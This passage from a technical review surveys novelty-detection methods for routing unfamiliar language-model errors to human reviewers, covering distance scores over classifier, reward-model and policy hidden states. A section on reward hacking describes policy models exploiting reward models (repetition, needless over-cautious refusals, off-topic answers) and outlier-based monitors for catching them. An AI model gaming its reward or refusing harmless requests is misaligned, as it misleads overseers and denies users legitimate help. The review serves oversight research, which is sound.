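To detect both kinds of shift, Chen and colleagues compute MD in the untouched space and in the fine-tuned space, rescale each to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on familiar texts, and average the two. At the same threshold, the average share of new texts missed was 36.5%, compared with 50.3% for the untouched space alone and 57.4% for the fine-tuned space alone. But averaging can also reintroduce the false alarms. Suppose a reworded old error has rescaled scores of 4 in the untouched space and 0 in the fine-tuned space, while a new error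 in familiar wording has scores of 0 and 3. The new error ranks first in the fine-tuned space, but the averages are 2 for the old error and 1.5 for the new one, so the old error ranks first in the combined score.

Scoring novelty by the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour can make a known but rare error type look new if k is too large. Uppaal and colleagues found that k = 1 worked best, and that detection in the fine-tuned space worsened once k exceeded the number of familiar examples in a class. If experts have labelled only five instances of an error, the tenth-nearest neighbour of a sixth instance must belong to a different class. With k = 10, the sixth instance could therefore look new even if it is almost identical to the other five.

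### Larger language models

Both Chen and colleagues and Uppaal and colleagues used models with at most a few hundred million parameters. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, repeated such tests on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model to write the correct label as text, without adding a classification layer, and used the hidden state of the last token as the embedding.

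In the harder test, half of the request types in one domain were familiar and the other half were new. Fine-tuning LLaMA raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.896 to 0.958 for banking requests and from 0.895 to 0.980 for travel requests. Fine-tuned RoBERTa reached only 0.821 on the banking requests. When the new texts came from different datasets, LLaMA's AUROC was above 0.99 both before and after fine-tuning.

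The fine-tuning method seems to matter. When Liu and colleagues added a classification layer and trained the model in the ordinary way, the distance scores got worse with training, as they had in RoBERTa. Training the model to write the label seems to preserve more of what it already encoded. But the preserved information probably includes style, so new wording may keep causing false alarms in a review queue.

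Model size also helped. Without fine-tuning, the 65-billion-parameter model reached 0.951 on banking requests and 0.959 on travel requests, close to the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. These models are more than three years old, so current ones may gain less from fine-tuning. Even the fine-tuned model made mistakes when new types of request were worded much like familiar ones. For example, it classified "what is the balance on my bills" as a familiar question about a bank balance.

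Liu and colleagues also varied the number of labelled examples. With one example per class, MD scored exactly 0.5 on banking requests, because each example was the mean of its own class, which left no variance to estimate. Cosine distance reached 0.905 with the same examples. With ten examples per class, MD reached 0.937 and cosine distance 0.968. Cosine distance may therefore be the safer choice for error types that experts have seen only a few times.

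A fine-tuned language model can also score novelty without labels or embeddings. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare the probability a model assigns to a text before and after fine-tuning on familiar texts. A text counts as unfamiliar if fine-tuning raised its probability only a little or lowered it. The model before fine-tuning has much the same role as the background set in the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD).

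### The argument that classifiers answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment of the distance formula can make a classifier's features reliable for detecting new classes. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training rewards a classifier only for features that help to separate its own labels.
2. A new class may differ from the familiar ones only in features that the labels do not require.
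3. The vectors of new and familiar items can then overlap, and no distance formula can separate them.
4. Even if the vectors do differ, only some directions show the difference, and these directions depend on the new class. Nobody can identify them from familiar data alone.

They conclude that the distance measures whether an item's features are unusual for the classifier, while the user wants to know whether the item comes from a different source.

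In the simplest example, the classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks confused dogs with cats. It labelled 95% of familiar images correctly, but MD detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

To find out how often this happens in larger classifiers, Li and colleagues ran an "oracle" test on four networks trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of objects. They trained a second, linear classifier to separate the vectors of familiar images from those of new images. This oracle has an advantage over a real novelty score because it is trained on labelled examples of what is new, but on the harder datasets it still could not separate the two groups cleanly. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as a limit for every method that uses these features. This is slightly too strong, since a curved boundary might separate some items that a linear one cannot, but the oracle's error is still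 a good indication of how much information is missing.

To test the fourth premise, they found the main directions of variation in the familiar and new images together, then computed MD using only 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever gave the best result. This raised MD's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, so irrelevant directions had been hiding differences present in the vectors. But the 32 directions that helped to detect one set of new images made detection worse on two other sets. RMD is designed to cancel irrelevant directions using familiar data alone, but it improved on MD little or not at all on the two transformer networks.

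All of these experiments used image classifiers. Li and colleagues' only test on language used a classifier that judged how two sentences were logically related, and it relied on the classifier's confidence instead of distances. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted about 96% of pairs based on image captions. These pairs had the same three labels as the familiar ones, so a reviewer who doesn't care about style might not want the score to flag them.

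There is less evidence on text, and *AP-OOD* (2026) describes OOD detection for natural language as still underexplored. But in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) found something similar to the fourth premise in BERT and RoBERTa. No single layer gave features that worked well for every kind of new text. Some texts are new because of a few unusual words, others because of their grammar or meaning, and different layers represent these properties best.

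The first premise fits a network trained from scratch better than a fine-tuned language model, which starts with many features it does not need for predicting its new labels. Fine-tuning may weaken these features without removing them, which would explain why stopping early helps. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining helps but found that it does not remove the problem. Even in the largest image model they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, overlapping features accounted for more than 5 percentage points of error on a hard dataset.

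The fourth premise also allows for rules that help on average. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) applied the nearest-class distance to three pretrained image models without fine-tuning them. They kept only the directions that together account for 95% or 99% of the variance within the familiar classes, depending on how the variance is spread. This did better than both plain MD and Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 comparisons of averages. The rule needs no examples of new images, but it can still discard a direction that matters.

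### Labels closer to the errors of interest

One reply to Li and colleagues is that a team can choose better labels. The difference between micrograms and milligrams does little to help a classifier sort medical answers by topic, but a classifier may need it to sort them by error type. Li and colleagues make a similar point about representations in general, saying that a good one captures the attributes that matter for the user's definition of "new" and ideally nothing else.

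The reply works well for Output A, which repeats the known levothyroxine overdose in new words. If "wrong unit" is one of the labels, A should fall in that cluster and get a low novelty score, which would remove the false alarm.

Output B, which recommends 100 milligrams of losartan to the same patient, is a harder case. Suppose the labels are "wrong unit", "missing warning" and "no error", and all the checked answers are about levothyroxine. The classifier can then recognise unit errors from the word "milligrams" alone, without encoding the drug. B contains that word, so it will probably land among the unit errors and get a low score. If the checked answers also cover other drugs, the classifier has to use the drug and the unit together, because 100 milligrams is a huge overdose of levothyroxine but an ordinary dose of losartan. B may then land in the "no error" cluster, where it again gets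 a low score and the reviewer is even less likely to look at it.

B would stand out only if one of the labels depended on whether a drug suits the patient's condition. A label for drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy might help a little, because the classifier would have to encode which drug an answer names. Labels for known errors can therefore help detect new errors that resemble them.

A catch-all label such as "other error" has the same limit. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "other" because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines and keyboards.

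The labels are also somewhat arbitrary. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) describes the error categories that researchers choose as a noisy proxy for the underlying ways a model fails, which nobody can observe directly. If one label, "wrong dose", covers both unit errors and misplaced decimal points, training may merge the two in the classifier's features. Reviewers who have seen only unit errors might then never see the first misplaced decimal point.

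Finer labels reduce this risk but are harder to apply consistently. *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort solutions with a single error into nine types, labelling each solution several times. The models sometimes gave the same solution different labels, and their accuracy was low, especially when the types weren't clearly separated. Current models probably do better, but vague definitions would make labelling difficult for humans too.

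A team can also update its labels as it finds new errors. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) proposes this for chatbots. Developers train a model on known types of error in conversations so that it can also separate types it has not seen. A language model then writes a definition for each new type, and the type joins the known ones. In a review queue, adding a type would mean either retraining the classifier and recomputing every embedding, or keeping the old embedding space and adding only a new class mean. Keeping the old space takes less compute, but that space may not separate the new type from the others.

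Updating the labels cannot help with an error that nobody has noticed yet. An answer might give the right drug, dose and warnings but cite a guideline that does not exist. If no label depends on citations, the classifier can place this answer in the middle of the "no error" cluster, where it gets one of the lowest novelty scores in the queue even though no reviewer has seen that kind of mistake.

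## Hidden states of reward models

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with the answer a rater preferred. This training doesn't require a list of error types, because a rater can reject an answer for a fault that nobody has named. If raters marked down answers that cite invented guidelines, the reward model may have learned to encode such citations, even if no classifier has a label for them. Developers use reward models to train policy models by reinforcement learning, so many teams already have one whose hidden states could supply embeddings for a novelty score.

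### From a prompt and an output to one score

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe the usual construction. Developers start from a language model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. They replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a linear layer that returns a single number. The model reads the prompt and the output together, and the new layer usually reads the last token's hidden state, z:

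r = w · z + b

Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the scores of two answers into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

P = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

The loss is −log P for the answer the rater chose. If the chosen answer scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

A novelty score uses the reward model's hidden state z instead of its reward r. Only one direction in the hidden space, w, affects the reward. The other directions hold whatever remains of the original language model's features. They also carry information about the prompt, so a routine answer to an unusual question may receive a high novelty score.

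Any change of style that alters the reward r must also move the hidden state z, because r can change by at most the length of w times the distance z moves. If adding bold text raises the reward by 2 and w has length 0.5, z has moved by at least 4. Evidence that reward models favour a style is therefore also evidence that their hidden states encode it.

### Why length, tone and formatting survive

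Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute such biases to compression. People judge an answer by its truth, safety, tone and much else, but the reward model must reduce all of this to one number. Traits that are easy to detect and often accompany approval, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, tend to survive the compression.

Length is the best-known example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that raters choose the longer answer more often than not. If the longer answer wins 60% of the pairs, a model that looks only at length agrees with the raters 60% of the time. But raters sometimes have good reasons to want more detail. According to the same paper, two methods of correcting reward models for length lowered their overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer.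 Correcting for length alone can also make a reward model rely more on flattery or expressed confidence.

The benchmark RM-Bench separates style from correctness. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), each correct and incorrect answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold. In Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal ones both answers have the same style, and in Hard ones the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that scored answers only on content would do well on all three.

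Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, tested six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. All six did much worse on the Hard comparisons than on the Easy ones, and four scored below the 50% expected from guessing. To find out where the models encode formatting, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown and then remove only the markup. They analysed the hidden states with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a hidden state as a few active features out of a large set. They then switched off the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown. These are the average accuracies over the six models:

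| Change to the hidden states | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Ten Markdown features switched off | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Average Markdown difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

Switching off the features narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard but left most of it. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from length, since the short answers differ from the others in more than markup. Most of the Markdown features were in layers 1 to 3, but Sun and colleagues searched only layers 0 to 9 because the autoencoders reproduced later layers poorly. Later layers may encode formatting too, and the effect on the reward shows that the information reaches the last layer.

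In the bottom row, Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain states from every hidden state. Accuracy on the Normal comparisons fell almost to chance, and they conclude that formatting and content are entangled in the raw states. This is plausible, but the method is crude because it also shifts the states of plain texts, and some of the drop may come from pushing states outside their usual range. After the subtraction, two of the models scored the plainer answer higher in about 80% of the Easy and Hard comparisons, whether or not it was correct. Subtracting one fixed vector from every embedding would not change a novelty score, because it leaves all the distances between embeddings unchanged.

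Tone can also affect a reward model's scores. When Sun and colleagues added small polite phrases to the rejected answers, the accuracy of one reward model fell from 65.5% to 61.0%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also treats paragraph breaks and exclamation marks as possible sources of bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that rewards are related to how typical a text is of a particular language model's writing. This typicality accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, and for 4% to 16% with individual models. A reference set from one policy model could therefore make another model's outputs look slightly unfamiliar because of style alone.

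### A bottleneck that keeps what predicts the preference

Miao and colleagues designed a reward model called InfoRM to discard features that do not help to predict preferences. Let X be the text, Y the rater's preference and S a short vector that the model computes from X. Training aims to maximise

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and is zero if they are independent. The first term is high if S predicts the preference well. The second is high if S contains details of the text that can't be inferred from the preference, and β sets the penalty for keeping them.

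Neither term is practical to compute exactly, so Miao and colleagues maximise a lower bound on the objective. An extra layer converts the hidden state into a mean m and a standard deviation s for each of 128 or 256 coordinates. The model draws S at random from these Gaussians, and a small network converts S into the reward. For each pair of answers, training maximises

log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) − β (KL_chosen + KL_rejected)

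The KL terms measure how far each answer's Gaussians are from a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One coordinate contributes

KL = ½ (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

This is zero when m = 0 and s = 1 for every text. The coordinate is then pure noise that doesn't depend on the text.

Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 1 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. The KL for each answer is 0.82, so with β = 0.1, the value that worked best for Miao and colleagues, the penalty for the pair is 0.16. If this coordinate alone raises the difference in reward from 0 to 2, the preference loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, ignoring the noise. This reduction of 0.57 exceeds the penalty, so training keeps the coordinate. Another coordinate might record whether the answer mentions breakfast. If raters do not care about this,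 the coordinate adds a penalty without reducing the loss, and training turns it into noise.

The bottleneck does not inherently distinguish good reasons for a preference from bad ones. Length predicts preferences to some extent, so the objective can favour keeping information about it. Miao and colleagues found that Llama2-7B wrote substantially shorter answers after training with InfoRM than after training with a standard reward model. This suggests that InfoRM rewards length less, but they did not test whether S still encodes it. InfoRM's overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 0.4 to 1.2 points higher than the standard model's. This is weak evidence about style, because a lower score on the Easy comparisons can cancel a higher one on the Hard comparisons, as largely happened in Sun and colleagues' results.

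For novelty scoring, a bigger problem is that a preference shows which answer is worse but not why. A well-informed rater would reject both the familiar levothyroxine overdose and Output B, which recommends losartan to the same patient. If a feature such as "dangerous medication advice" is enough to rank both below the right answer, the bottleneck encourages the model to discard the drug's name. B's representation could then be close to that of the known mistake, giving B a low novelty score. Output A might be easier to score correctly. It makes the same mistake as the familiar answer, at a similar length and without special formatting, so their representations should also be close, as a reviewer would want.

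### Outputs that exploit the reward

Reward hacking occurs when a policy model learns to produce outputs that get high rewards but people would not prefer. Miao and colleagues tested whether such outputs stand out in InfoRM's space. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on example conversations, trained reward models on Anthropic's preference data, and then used reinforcement learning to increase the fine-tuned models' rewards. They collected answers on fifteen datasets before and after reinforcement learning, and used GPT-4 to identify which of the later answers showed reward hacking.

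The reference set was the answers from before reinforcement learning. For all four models and all fifteen datasets, the hacked answers had much larger Mahalanobis distances from this set than the other answers from after reinforcement learning, which mostly overlapped with it. The result is impressively broad, but the labels limit what it means. Miao and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to flag an answer as hacked if it repeated itself severely, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution or strayed far from the question. These criteria don't cover a fluent answer that names the wrong drug. Each of the three faults also changes much of the text, so a sentence encoder might detect many of the flagged answers too, but the paper does not compare InfoRM with one.

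They also compared distance formulas within InfoRM's space, using Llama2-7B on the AlpacaFarm dataset. MD separated the hacked answers clearly. With Euclidean distance, the hacked answers overlapped heavily with the others, and with cosine distance, nearly all answers scored close to zero. One likely reason MD worked better is that hacked answers deviate in directions along which the earlier answers hardly vary. If the earlier answers were uniform in style, a harmless change of style would also stand out under MD. A comparison on one model and one dataset is too narrow to show that MD is the best choice for reward-model states in general.

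Miao and colleagues found outliers in the space of a standard reward model that were not hacked answers, and they conclude that the link between outliers and reward hacking is unique to InfoRM. Their evidence is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot. t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but does not preserve larger distances, so a point that looks isolated on the plot may not be an outlier in the full space. Comparing the AUROC of MD in the standard model's space and in InfoRM's would be a better test.

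### The share of outliers

Miao and colleagues turn the distances into a measure called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP):

1. Calculate the squared MD of each new output from the answers that preceded reinforcement learning.
2. Assume that those earlier answers have a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. Their squared distances then follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of d squared standard normal variables.
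3. Find the probability p that an ordinary answer would have a distance at least this large.
4. Count the output as an outlier if p is below 0.01. MOP is the share of outputs that are outliers.

With 128 dimensions, ordinary answers have an average squared distance of 128, and the cutoff is about 168. If the Gaussian assumption holds, 1% of ordinary answers exceed the cutoff by chance, so a MOP of 0.01 does not indicate a problem.

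When Miao and colleagues trained policy models with a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Using this rise to decide when to stop training improved the resulting model. They also tried penalising the distance during training, by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward, and this kept MOP low. The low MOP is weak evidence that the penalty reduced reward hacking, because MOP measures the same distance that the training penalised. GPT-4's judgements of answer quality are more independent evidence. On one set of safety prompts, GPT-4 preferred the answers of the Llama2-7B model trained with the penalty in 41% of comparisons and those of the model trained without it in 18%. The rest were ties.

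Two adjustments make the 1% error rate uncertain. Miao and colleagues make the data more nearly Gaussian by removing samples with large distances. If the removed samples include ordinary answers from the reference set, the estimated variance shrinks, and more than 1% of new ordinary answers may exceed the cutoff. They also apply a mapping that preserves local differences and makes hacked answers stand out more. This may well improve detection, but the chi-squared test then depends on the mapped vectors being Gaussian. A team could check the real error rate by applying the whole procedure to ordinary answers held out of the reference set.

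The choice of reference set also matters for a reviewer. InfoRM's distance measures how far an output lies from the policy model's outputs before reinforcement learning, not from the reward model's training data or from outputs experts have checked. If experts have already checked fifty needless refusals to explain how paracetamol works, the fifty-first still gets a high score because it is far from the earlier policy's answers. A review queue would need to add the checked refusals to the reference set.

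Miao and colleagues also give a proof that links their distance to uncertainty about the reward. The proof assumes that the preference data come from the same distribution as the model's answers before reinforcement learning. This assumption is doubtful in their experiments, because the example conversations and the preference data came from different collections.

### Other novelty measures in reward-model states

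*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) uses the reward model's own training data as the reference set. It adds up the last-layer embeddings e of all the chosen and rejected answers in the matrix

M = λI + Σ e eᵀ

The uncertainty of a new output's reward is then proportional to √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where e is now the new output's embedding. This resembles MD but measures from zero instead of the mean, and the uncertainty falls as the training set grows. Suppose λ is 1 and 99 training embeddings all lie at (1, 0). M is then diagonal, with entries 100 and 1. A new output at (1, 0) gets √(1/100) = 0.1 and one at (0, 1) gets 1, so the second output's reward is ten times as uncertain. Such a score can show where the reward model had little training data. A mistake that is common in that data would still get a low score, even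 if a hospital's reviewers had never seen it.

Answers can exploit a reward model without being far from its training data. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a policy model, with weak, medium and strong penalties for departing from the original model. They averaged the token vectors from the reward model's second-to-last layer and measured the cosine distance to the mean of its training data. The strongly penalised version's answers were slightly closer to that mean than the weakly penalised version's (about 0.163 versus 0.175). Yet the strongly penalised version later showed the most reward hacking by their measure, and their three reward models disagreed more about its rewards.

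This is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from three settings and one family of models. The reward models were trained on general chat, but the answers were solutions to school mathematics problems, so the distances may mostly reflect the change of subject. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that a strong penalty pushes answers out of the reward model's training distribution, but this conclusion contradicts their own distances. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that the pattern in InfoRM's space will appear with another reward model, reference set and distance.

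In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict a frozen reward model's hidden states on typical answers from the policy model. A new answer's novelty score is the network's squared prediction error, which should be lower for familiar answers than for unfamiliar ones. This method does not use distances to stored examples.

They used this score to choose among as many as 512 answers to each school mathematics problem. Choosing the answer with the highest reward gave an accuracy of 79.3% at the best number of candidates but only 71.5% with all 512, because a larger pool contains more wrong answers that the reward model scores highly. Subtracting the novelty score from the reward raised these figures to 82.6% and 81.1%. With features from a random network instead, accuracy with all 512 candidates never exceeded 75%. The reward model's learned features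 therefore help, although the experiment doesn't show whether they work better than a sentence encoder's features.

A larger predictor network halved the prediction error but selected slightly worse answers. Yu and colleagues suggest that its predictions had also become too accurate on unfamiliar answers.

One of their examples suggests the score also responds to format. The prompt asked for the final number after a row of hash signs. A long, wrong answer without the hash signs ranked first among 1,000 by reward but fell to 996th after the novelty penalty. A short, correct answer to another problem, with the hash signs, rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues think the missing format probably made the first answer look unfamiliar. If so, a correct answer without the hash signs could also get a high novelty score, and part of the gain in accuracy may come from avoiding badly formatted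 answers.

A team that already has examples of exploited rewards could instead train a detector on the reward model's states. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) does this with exploits found by a second policy model. The detector may miss a mistake unlike any of the exploits it was trained on.

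## Activations of the model that wrote the output

A reward model computes its hidden states from a finished answer. The policy model computes its own while generating the answer, so a team that runs the model can save them with almost no extra computation. These states depend on the prompt, the model and the layer as well as the text, so the same sentence can get a different novelty score if the prompt, model or layer changes.

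The policy model's hidden states for an output depend on the prompt, because output tokens attend to it. Output B would be ordinary advice for a patient with high blood pressure, but it is wrong for the thyroid patient. A sentence encoder that receives only the output gives it the same embedding in both cases. The policy model's hidden states can differ, so a distance computed from them may reflect the mistake. As with reward-model states, though, a known mistake can look new after an unfamiliar prompt.

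Each model has its own activation space, so vectors from different models aren't directly comparable. After an update, a team can get comparable vectors by running old outputs through the new model. But it has to do this for the whole reference set, and the new model might never have written those outputs itself.

The choice of layer matters because the last layer's hidden state determines the probability of every possible next token. If two passages make different next tokens likely, their last-layer states must differ. Output A expresses the known overdose in new words, so many of its last-layer states must differ from the familiar answer's, even if the model represents the mistake in the same way. This constraint doesn't apply to earlier layers.

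### States over the prompt and states over the output

In a model that writes from left to right, prompt tokens cannot attend to the output, so their hidden states are the same whatever the model writes next. A score based on these states can detect an unusual question, but it gives every answer to that question the same value. Outputs A and B answer the same question about the same patient, so a score can rank one above the other only if it uses hidden states from the output tokens.

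In 2022, Ren and colleagues compared the two kinds of state in models that are small by current standards. One wrote one-sentence summaries and had learned from BBC articles. The other translated English into French. Both had an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output while attending to the encoder's states. The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) normally uses class labels, which summaries and translations lack, so they adapted it as follows:

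1. Average the encoder's last-layer states for each training input, and fit a Gaussian to these input embeddings.
2. Run the human-written summaries or translations through the decoder, average its last-layer states in the same way, and fit a second Gaussian to these output embeddings.
3. Give the model a broad collection of web text and let it write its own outputs. Fit one background Gaussian to the inputs and another to the outputs.
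4. Compute the RMD of a new input from the two input Gaussians, and that of a new output from the two output Gaussians.

The model writes the background outputs, so people don't have to summarize thousands of web pages. The model also tends to make more mistakes on unfamiliar text, which increases the contrast with the human-written outputs. The two output Gaussians therefore differ in who wrote the text as well as in its subject. A review queue would avoid mixing these two differences if the same model wrote both the checked and the background outputs.

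The hardest test for the summariser was to distinguish CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones. The perplexity of the model's own summaries had an AUROC of only 0.424. The model was on average slightly more confident about the unfamiliar articles. Scores based on hidden states did better:

| Score | States over the article | States over the summary |
|---|---|---|
| MD | 0.651 | 0.944 |
| RMD | 0.828 | 0.958 |
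| Distance to the 1,000th-nearest neighbour | 0.887 | 0.860 |
| Linear classifier trained on BBC articles and web text | 0.997 | 0.989 |

The classifier's training data included no CNN or Daily Mail articles, yet the classifier detected them almost perfectly from the article states. The states therefore contained the information needed to distinguish these articles, but MD gave it too little weight.

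One reason the summary states worked so well with MD may be that some of the model's summaries were unlike any normal summary. For several ordinary CNN and Daily Mail news stories, it wrote only "All images are copyrighted". Ren and colleagues suggest that bad summaries, which may repeat themselves or miss the subject, look very different from good ones. In translation, by contrast, the input states usually did slightly better than the output states.

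These results cannot separate the effects of content, style and processing. The decoder attends to the article while it writes the summary, so the article's house style can affect the summary's hidden states even if the summary itself is in the usual BBC style.

The distances were also a weak guide to which outputs from a single source were bad. Human raters graded 100 summaries from each of four sources, and Ren and colleagues compared the grades with the scores using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Across all four sources, lower output RMD went with better summaries, with a τ of 0.385. Within the BBC articles, τ was only 0.053, so the score ordered about 53% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties. It was 0.177 within the CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.314 within chat transcripts. Much of the overall correlation therefore came from differences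 between the sources. A hospital's review queue may be closer to the single-source case, since all its outputs come from one model doing one job.

### Legal texts and shared vocabulary

The translation model was trained on a collection used for a yearly translation contest, and legal documents were one of the nine new sets. None of the scores, including perplexity and two separate models that estimate translation quality, detected legal documents reliably, with all AUROCs between 0.355 and 0.511. Output RMD had the lowest AUROC, so it tended to rank legal texts as more familiar than held-out texts from the training collection. Changing the background from one web collection to another lowered its AUROC to 0.259.

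Ren and colleagues looked for an explanation in the vocabulary. They counted how many of the distinct words in each set also occurred in a sample of the training data. For the legal texts the share was 48.8%, higher than for any other set and even higher than the 45.4% for the held-out texts. They also combined the shares for sequences of one to four words into an overall figure. Sorting the sets by this figure gives nearly the reverse of their order by input RMD:

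| New texts | Overall overlap | AUROC of input RMD |
|---|---|---|
| Software texts, Koran, subtitles, Reddit comments | 2.5% to 4.0% | 0.943 to 0.969 |
| Medical texts and three sets of news | 4.3% to 5.1% | 0.798 to 0.866 |
| Legal texts | 7.7% | 0.389 |

One would expect this pattern if the distance largely followed shared wording. The pattern does not prove that it did, because there are only nine sets and the ones with less overlap also differ more in subject and style.

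Alternatively, the legal texts may really have been familiar to the model. It translated them better than any other set, averaging 0.781 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, compared with 0.674 for the held-out texts. The low scores would then be a reasonable description of what the model could handle, and the mistake would be to assume that text from a different source must be unfamiliar.

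Both explanations suggest that Output B could get a low score, since it nearly copies an answer in the reference set and the model produces such sentences easily. However, the results are averages over whole collections, and Ren and colleagues did not test the effect of changing a single word.

### Leverage: novelty against what has already been checked

Most current chat models have no separate encoder. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, used the last-layer states of such models to choose which answers to check. Their aim was to find a correct answer with as few checks as possible, and they note that this could save money when the checker is an expert. The method works as follows:

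1. Have the model write thousands of answers to one question.
2. Average the last-layer states over each answer's tokens. Shorten the average to 512 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves distances, and subtract the mean over all the answers. Call the result h.
3. Pick the first answer at random.
4. Score every answer against those already picked, add the one with the highest score, and repeat.

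The score is

novelty(h) = hᵀM⁻¹h, where M = λI + Σ hⱼhⱼᵀ

The sum runs over the answers already picked, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number, set to 1 in these experiments, that makes M invertible. The same matrix appeared in a measure of uncertainty based on reward-model states. The score is closely related to leverage in statistics, which also includes the new item in the sum. Including it turns a score of s into s/(1 + s) and leaves the ranking unchanged.

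The score is also close to MD. Suppose there are n reference embeddings with a mean of zero and a variance of v in some direction. A new output with coordinate l in that direction gets l²/v from MD and l²/(λ + nv) from this score. If λ is 0, the score is MD divided by n. A positive λ has the same effect as adding λ/n to every variance, so it matters less as the reference set grows.

For example, if λ is 1 and reviewers have checked one answer, at (3, 0), M is diagonal with entries 10 and 1. A repeat of the checked answer scores 9/10 = 0.9, while an answer at (0, 2) scores 4 and comes first. Once reviewers have checked the answer at (0, 2), the second entry becomes 5 and a repeat of that answer scores 0.8. After ten such answers, a repeat scores about 0.1. This is convenient for a review queue because each check lowers the scores of similar outputs without recomputing the other embeddings.

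However, the first check also lowers the score of an answer at (0, −2) from 4 to 0.8, even though that answer lies on the opposite side of the mean from the one checked. A nearest-neighbour distance would still count it as new. More generally, the score depends on which directions reviewers have covered, so it can be low for an unusual combination of those directions.

#### What the method found

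Tuyls and colleagues mostly used pools of 6,400 answers and counted how many the checker had to read before finding a correct one. If c of N answers are correct, a checker reading in random order needs to read (N + 1)/(c + 1) answers on average, or about 100 when 63 of 6,400 are correct. With the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the leverage order improved on random order by more than 50% for two sets of mathematics problems, a set of programming tasks and an arithmetic puzzle called the Game of 24.

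The strongest models almost always benefited from the method, while weak ones such as Qwen2.5-0.5B gained nothing or did worse than with random order. The benefit was largest on hard questions. On the hardest Game of 24 puzzles, the model Phi-4 needed about a third as many checks. The method did not help when Tuyls and colleagues made the models' word choices much more random. They suspect that incoherent answers look novel in the space but are rarely correct.

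All answers in a pool come from the same model and prompt, so neither can explain the differences in score. The gains suggest that the hidden states reflect differences in how the answers solve the problem, since varied phrasing alone would be unlikely to produce correct answers sooner. But answers that use different methods usually differ in wording too, and the main comparison was with random order, so it does not show whether a sentence encoder would have done as well.

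The largest gain was for protein sequences, where the average number of checks fell from 240.3 to 6.7. The embeddings came from a separate protein model instead of the one that wrote the sequences. A prediction program replaced laboratory tests in determining which sequences were plausible.

A reviewer also has a different goal, which is to find new mistakes rather than one correct answer. When Tuyls and colleagues used the score as an extra reward in training, they switched it off for questions where every answer was wrong, because rewarding novelty there made results worse. Those are the cases where a reviewer would most want to know which wrong answers are new.

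Later results are mixed. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) added an exploration bonus of this kind while training a small model to write fiction. On one benchmark, the model trained with the bonus beat the untrained model in 60.0% of comparisons, while the model trained without it did so in 73.9%. On another, the bonus raised the score from 80.9 to 82.2. A representation that helps to find different solutions to a mathematics problem may therefore be less useful when style is part of the task.

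*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting closer to a review queue, because the reference set consists of answers that people have already compared. The method subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's in each pair and builds M from these differences. A new pair scores highly if it differs in a way that few earlier pairs did. Subtraction should also remove some of what the prompt contributes to both embeddings. The embeddings are hidden states from a frozen copy of the model, so old and new vectors stay comparable while the policy model changes.

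### Detecting a change in how the model reaches its answer

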